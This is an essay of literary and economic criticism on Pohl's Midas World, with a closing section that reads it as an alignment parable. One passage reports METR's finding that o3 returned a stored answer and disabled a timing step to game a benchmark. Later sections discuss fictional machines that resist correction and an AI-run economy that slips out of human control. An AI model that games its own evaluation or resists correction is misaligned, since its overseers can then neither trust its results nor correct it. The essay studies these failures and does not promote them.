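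Lillian and Myron Albright, a friendly human couple, move into an all-robot apartment building. Langford suggests they may see themselves as slumming. They make friends with Ralph, a robot archaeologist who keeps a dog called Cissie, but they complain about the noise and the garbage, and the other tenants find the complaints petty. One robot points out that there are only two humans against a couple of hundred robots, but this doesn't reassure another robot, Gregory, who says the Albrights are organic and might start to reproduce.

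Delaney says that the robots suspect the couple of being "block-busters". Blockbusters were property dealers in mid-twentieth-century American cities who told white homeowners that Black families were moving in, bought the frightened owners' houses cheaply and resold them to Black buyers at high prices. Pohl has the robots voice the same fears as the white homeowners, including the worry about how fast the newcomers breed. That worry is odd because robots are built on assembly lines and have outnumbered people since O'Hare's day.

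The reversal isn't exact, because the robots also fear gentrification, in which richer newcomers change a neighbourhood to suit themselves and push out its old residents. They have some reason to fear it, since two humans have already begun telling a couple of hundred robots to turn their radios down, and robots have spent the whole book rearranging their lives around what humans like. The prejudice is still ugly, and the Albrights have done nothing to deserve what follows.

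The robots flood the ventilation system with the smells of rotting garbage, dead rats and cat litter, and the Albrights leave. A reader on Goodreads notes that these robots cannot harm humans, which would explain why they use smells, which injure nobody. They know as much about people as the robots in "The Servant of the People", but use that knowledge to drive the Albrights out rather than to spare someone pain.

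For once the robots gain. They have no quota to meet and no audience to perform for, and they want a building where nobody complains. Ralph joins in the eviction. His research has turned up the notes in which Amadeus predicts that the human race will probably use its new powers to destroy itself, and adds, "And, frankly, I can't wait."

### Seven stories or one book

Langford enjoyed most of the parts of *Midas World* but thought they "fail to make a coherent whole". He found the 1954 premise too large and too silly for the quieter stories around it, and thought the low-key "Servant" and "Neighbors" differed almost as much from the exuberant "Farmer" and "Lord". Kirkus Reviews called the stories a middling-to-good mix, sometimes implausible, with often misdirected satire and no clear theme.

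Amadeus does little to connect the book's stories. "The Fire-Bringer" ends at his deathbed, where a member of the hospital staff says that a man treated as he was might want to get back at the human race. "I already did," he says. His notes in "The New Neighbors" express the same grudge, but he has nothing to do with the five stories in between, and Langford didn't think a link between the first and last stories could disguise how different they all are.

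The robots are better evidence that the book is unified. In "The Midas Plague", engineers decide what the robots want. A generation or two later, the robots can vote and are numerous enough to win elections, but they give way to O'Hare out of consideration. In Zeb's Chicago they still perform for people, though hardly any people are left to watch, and by the last story they live in the city for themselves and turn humans away. Kirkus Reviews describes much the same sequence in its plot summary, though it concludes that the book has no theme, and Langford himself says that "The New Neighbors" completes a process begun in "Servant".

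Two stories don't fit the pattern of robots gaining independence. Trumie's robots are only tools, and Langford thought Trumie's story didn't belong in the book. In "The Lord of the Skies", the robots on Earth are back to plain labour, though by that point in the sequence they should be becoming more independent.

Zeb's march is also hard to explain, since O'Hare had won robots equal rights long before. Thom's proposal about fractional votes suggests an explanation. If only advanced robots had full voting rights, a simple farmhand may never have had a vote, and the robots who could vote may not have cared much what happened to him. Pohl may not have intended this, but it would make the robots' progress much more like ours.

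SFcrowsnest's reviewer complains that Pohl got side-tracked, and that after giving everybody unlimited wealth he shows people simply leaving for the stars instead of showing how they coped with it. The review passes over "The Lord of the Skies", which does show this through Michael, who is what the consumers have become. The book begins with a man who is ashamed of letting robots wear out his trousers and ends with Michael, who lets them wear out the Earth. His story fits the robots' history worst of any in the book, but it completes the history of the consumers.

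## The book as a parable about economics and AI

Pohl's narrator explains why the factories in "The Midas Plague" don't simply make less by comparing plenty to an addiction. Robots won people over by bringing plenty, which the narrator calls "a habit-forming drug". An addict can stop taking it altogether but can't reduce the dose, and the convulsions that follow stopping may wreck the body.

This is a poor answer, because doctors often wean patients off addictive drugs by reducing the dose, and Pohl never says what the economic convulsions would be. His first readers knew from experience what these might be, since many had lived through the Depression of the 1930s, when factories closed, workers lost their wages, and even fewer people could buy what the remaining factories made.

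In *Economics in Science Fiction*, an essay for the Libertarian Futurist Society, Stoddard (2023) finds this fear of general overproduction behind both the story and Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932). Huxley's planners judge new sports by how elaborate their equipment is. Morey Fry similarly boasts to his boss that his new gambling machine has more than eighteen thousand moving parts. Stoddard's other example is Robert Heinlein's *Beyond This Horizon*, in which the government keeps issuing money so that people can buy everything the economy produces.

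Stoddard considers the fear a fallacy. The French economist Jean-Baptiste Say rejected it in the early nineteenth century, and John Maynard Keynes revived it during the Depression. Heinlein illustrated the reasoning in an early novel, *For Us, the Living*, with a card game in which the owners' profits vanish from the economy. Stoddard replies that owners invest their profits, which pay for buildings, equipment and labour.

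That is a good reply to Heinlein, whose consumers want goods they can't afford. It doesn't address Pohl's problem, because Morey and Cherry Fry already have all the goods they want. If the companies in their world invested their profits in new factories, the Frys would have to consume even more.

### Prices and rent seeking

The blog post *Rent Seeking in SF* (2025) makes a better objection, which is that in a market, unwanted goods become cheaper, some firms go bankrupt, plants stand idle and output eventually falls to match demand.

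In Pohl's story, the tag on Cherry's ruby bracelet shows ration points, and the Frys earn credit for taking the bracelet, so its price is in effect below zero. Wholesale electricity prices also sometimes fall below zero on very windy or sunny days. Generators then have to pay to supply power, which gives them a reason to switch off. Pohl's factories have no such reason to stop, because the law makes households get rid of the surplus.

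The post explains the law as rent seeking, which means gaining income through favourable state rules without adding value. Manufacturers facing a glut have lobbied for guaranteed customers, and the state has provided them. The post compares these manufacturers with American farmers the government pays to destroy crops, and with "zombie firms" that survive on cheap money and state support.

Rent seeking supplies the motive for compulsion that "The Fire-Bringer" leaves out, since companies would need something like the Ration Board to guarantee sales to people who don't want the goods. It would also justify Langford's description of the story, in his Ansible review, as a caricature of capitalist mores. That description is otherwise odd, because a government office gives the orders in the story's economy.

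Still, Pohl doesn't show any manufacturer asking for the quotas in the 1954 story, and the one company readers see is itself under pressure from the Board. It is also hard to say what the rent would be, because people normally seek extra income to spend it, and in Morey's world having to consume more is a punishment. A factory owner might want rank or leisure instead, but Pohl doesn't connect either with sales. The theory fits the 1983 book, with its grasping corporations in "The Fire-Bringer", better than it fits the original story.

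### A hundred units made, thirty wanted

A small example with invented numbers illustrates the waste. Suppose factories make 100 units of goods and people want 30. Each unit takes one unit of resources to make, and each wanted unit gives somebody one unit of benefit. A person who uses up an unwanted unit loses half a unit of benefit in time and discomfort. Dumping an unwanted unit takes a tenth of a unit of resources, and so does checking that a household has used it up. Having a robot wear out an unwanted unit takes a fifth of a unit of resources.

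| Policy | Human benefit | Resources spent | Goods used up, as the Board counts them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make only 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Make 100, dump 70 | 30 | 107 | 30 |
| Make 100, force people to use them all | −5 | 107 | 100 |
| Make 100, let robots use 70 | 30 | 114 | 100 |

Morey's scheme moves his society from the third row to the fourth. People gain 35 units of benefit, so they have good reason to be pleased with him. But they would be just as well off if the factories dumped the surplus, and society would also save 84 units of resources if the factories never made it. The officials in Washington are proud that their worn-out shoes can go back to the factories as raw material, but new shoes could go back too, without robots wearing them out first.

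The satisfaction circuits make the waste worse. Robots work harder when they get to keep what they make, so suppose output rises to 130. The robots now have 100 units to wear out, the whole process uses 150 units of resources, and people still benefit by only 30.

The table leaves out any benefit to the robots. If a robot really enjoys its hat, the surplus does somebody some good, which answers Morey's question about what is in it for the robots. But it is hard to know how much weight to give a desire that an engineer chose to suit the stockpile and can switch to gloves a few minutes later.

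### Robots as prosumers

In *Lessons from science fiction*, Ryder calls the robots that make hats and then squabble over them prosumers, a term that the futurist Alvin Toffler introduced in *The Third Wave* (1980) for people who both produce and consume a good. Toffler hoped that prosumers would close the gap between producers and consumers and bring about a more humane civilization. Ryder thinks this hope was naive, and that Pohl had described the darker side of the idea decades earlier.

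One of his examples comes from *The Space Merchants*, whose hero is trapped in a food plant. He comes off shift dehydrated and buys squirts of a soft drink at twenty-five cents each. On payday he is eight dollars deeper in debt. He has to work to pay for what he must consume to keep working. The robots in the hat factory are in much the same position, though they enjoy it.

Ryder's larger argument is that Pohl's human consumers already behave like machines, and he asks what will be left for them once consumption is so standardized that a robot can do it. He sees the same thing happening to social media users, who gain status by posting pictures of their purchases and holidays. The comparison fits in one respect, because Morey must also prove that he has consumed, and the proof matters more than whether he enjoyed it.

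Morey isn't a very good machine, though, because he resents the rejected trousers, deceives the inspectors and gets drunk. Pohl is also more cheerful than Ryder about what will be left. Once the robots take over the consuming, people like Morey can live as Cherry's parents do.

### Too little appetite or too little income

Economists who worry about automation usually fear that people will want things they can't pay for. Pohl imagines the opposite problem, in which people can have anything but don't want it.

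*Robots Are Us* (Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues, 2015) models an economy in which smart machines take people's jobs, or at least their good jobs. People then can't afford what the machines make, so more supply eventually reduces demand. In the model, careful redistribution can prevent this, but blunt measures, such as making all technology open-source, could make things worse.

*Robots* (2015), a companion paper by three of the same economists, Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda, shows the mechanism in a simpler model. People work and save when young, then live on their savings when old. They can invest in ordinary machines, which need workers, or in robots, which don't. When robots become more productive, savers put more money into them and less into ordinary machines. Workers then have less equipment to work with, so their wages fall.

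The generation that has already earned its wages does well, because it gets a higher return on its savings. Later generations get the higher return too, but they have lower wages to save from. In the long run they are worse off if

$$\frac{\epsilon}{1-\epsilon} > s$$

where $\epsilon$ is the share of income that goes to machines in firms that employ people, and $s$ is the fraction of their income that the young save. If the machines' share is a third, the left side comes to a half. Doubling the productivity of robots then cuts wages by about 29 per cent, and later generations lose unless they save at least half of what they earn.

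The government can repair the damage by taxing the old on their returns and compensating the young for their lost wages. Sachs and colleagues show that every generation then gains from better robots. Their government has a much easier job than the Ration Board, because it hands out money to people who want to spend it. People in the model always want more because each extra unit of consumption adds to their happiness, though less than the last one did. Pohl's story only works if extra consumption makes people worse off.

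The current debate about AI has mostly focused on income. In *The Dangerous Paradox of A.I. Abundance* (*The New Yorker*, January 2026), Cassidy draws on Marx and Keynes to consider how AI may affect workers and inequality.

MIT FutureTech's *What will be scarce?* (2026) comes closer to Pohl. It argues that even if machines can make almost everything very cheaply, something will still be scarce, and that economists should begin by working out what. Its main example is Starbucks, which could easily automate making coffee and tried to for some years. The company then decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas per store. Its chief executive said handwritten notes on cups, ceramic cups and better seats had persuaded customers to stay longer.

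Long before AI made the question urgent, Pohl asked what stays scarce when goods are abundant, but the scarcity in his answer is artificial. Morey is short of time only because the law fills his week with consuming. Starbucks customers prefer a person behind the counter without any law requiring it, so human service would stay scarce even if the Ration Board were abolished.

### Three aims and no needs

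Pohl wrote the story before AI alignment existed as a field, and nobody in it worries that the machines have the wrong goals, so reading it as a parable about alignment is an interpretation. But the story supports this reading a good deal, because it separates aims that people usually expect to go together.

The factories are run to produce goods, the Board counts the goods households have used up, and Morey's altered robots enjoy using goods up. All three aims can succeed completely without anyone getting something they need.

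Worn-out trousers are ordinarily quite good evidence that somebody needed trousers, so wear can serve as a proxy measure, a countable stand-in for what people want. Once the Board penalises households for returning trousers in good condition, they start wearing trousers out on purpose, and wear no longer shows need. Morey's butler satisfies the measure in full by hitting golf balls against a wall. In the table above, making only 30 units is the best policy for people and resources together, but it ties for the lowest score on the Board's count.

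In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell used the name "King Midas problem" for a machine that harms someone by achieving exactly the goal that person gave it. He traced the worry to Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics. In a 1960 article in *Science*, Wiener considered machines that act too fast for people to interrupt. He warned that anyone who starts such a machine should be sure its purpose is the one they really want.

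Today's AI systems provide small examples. In June 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported that it had asked OpenAI's o3 to write a fast program for a calculation. The program o3 wrote found the correct answer in the computer's memory, where the scoring system had stored it for comparison, and returned it. It also disabled a step that the scoring system needed to time it properly. By the scoring system's measure the program was very fast, but it hadn't done the calculation.

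Morey's butler does much the same thing with golf balls. METR's staff treated the trick as cheating because they still wanted a fast program, but when the Board's officials discover Morey's trick, they make him a hero and spread it across the country. The officials have been counting worn-out goods for so long that they no longer seem to want anything else.

The legend of Midas fits the story less well than Pohl's title suggests. Midas went hungry because of his own wish, whereas Morey lives under quotas set by senior officials, who presumably live like Judge Elon, with a small house and very little they have to consume. People are slower to correct a bad goal they have set when someone else has to live with the results.

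### Factories that nobody can stop

Pohl's machines also don't meet Wiener's condition, since people can interrupt them at any time. The machines at Morey's plant guide themselves, but they start only when he presses a button, and a colleague checks his figures for the raw materials. A different setting turns the hat robots into glove robots, and the Board could order fewer hats if it wanted to.

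The error is in the institution, so better machines would do little to correct it. Russell proposes building machines that are uncertain about what people want and therefore watch, ask and accept correction. The robots that stand down for Congressman O'Hare behave somewhat like this. Such a butler would have noticed that Morey hated his quota, but could not have reduced it.

Philip K. Dick's "Autofac", which *Galaxy* published in November 1955, nineteen months after "The Midas Plague", is about machines that do resist correction. A network of automatic factories has kept supplying the survivors of a world war for five years, and is using up the resources they need to rebuild. Some survivors destroy a delivery, and the truck radios for an identical replacement. They then pretend to be disgusted by the milk. The truck gives them a checklist for complaints, and in a blank space they write that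 the product is "thoroughly pizzled".

The nonsense complaint at least brings out a machine that can talk, but it can't understand that people might not want the factories at all. The network has a procedure for handling reports of bad milk but not for a request to stop. The men finally set neighbouring factories fighting over scarce materials. In the ruins of one, they find a hidden level from which the factory is sending out metal seeds that will grow into new factories.

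Pohl used a similar idea in "The Waging of the Peace", a story outside the *Midas World* series. Its automatic factories, deep underground and almost invulnerable, keep making consumer goods after a new president bans advertising, and armed trucks bring the goods out. The factories learn from each attack how to resist the next, until a few men get inside by disguising themselves as raw materials and cut off the supply. Another truck appears at the picnic held to celebrate, because the factory has learned to make its products out of pure force fields, without any materials.

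These two stories are much closer than "The Midas Plague" to what most alignment researchers fear, because their characters know exactly what is wrong and still can't fix it. Morey's society could fix its problem quickly, but its officials don't think of the solution.

"A Disneyland Without Children", a recent short story about AI, combines the two kinds of failure. Two astronauts reach a planet covered in factories that make and then recycle computers, jewellery, clothes and purple plush toys. There are no customers left. The astronauts learn from a record in a cave that companies handed their decisions to AI systems, which did well by every measure and increasingly traded with one another. Governments tried too late to regulate them. The last inhabitant is rich on paper but can't find food. The title comes from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and the story's author names an essay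 by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano as the main inspiration for the plot, so there is no reason to assume that Pohl influenced it.

An obvious objection to this story is that companies can't survive without customers. Pohl's satisfaction circuits suggest one answer, since a builder who can make a machine want things can also make it a customer. Before Morey's reform, the Frys are miserable but necessary, because somebody has to use up what the factories make. Afterwards, the robots can do it. Pohl presents this as a happy ending, and it is one as long as people control the factories and the Board. The people in "A Disneyland Without Children" lost that control, and the factories kept running without them.
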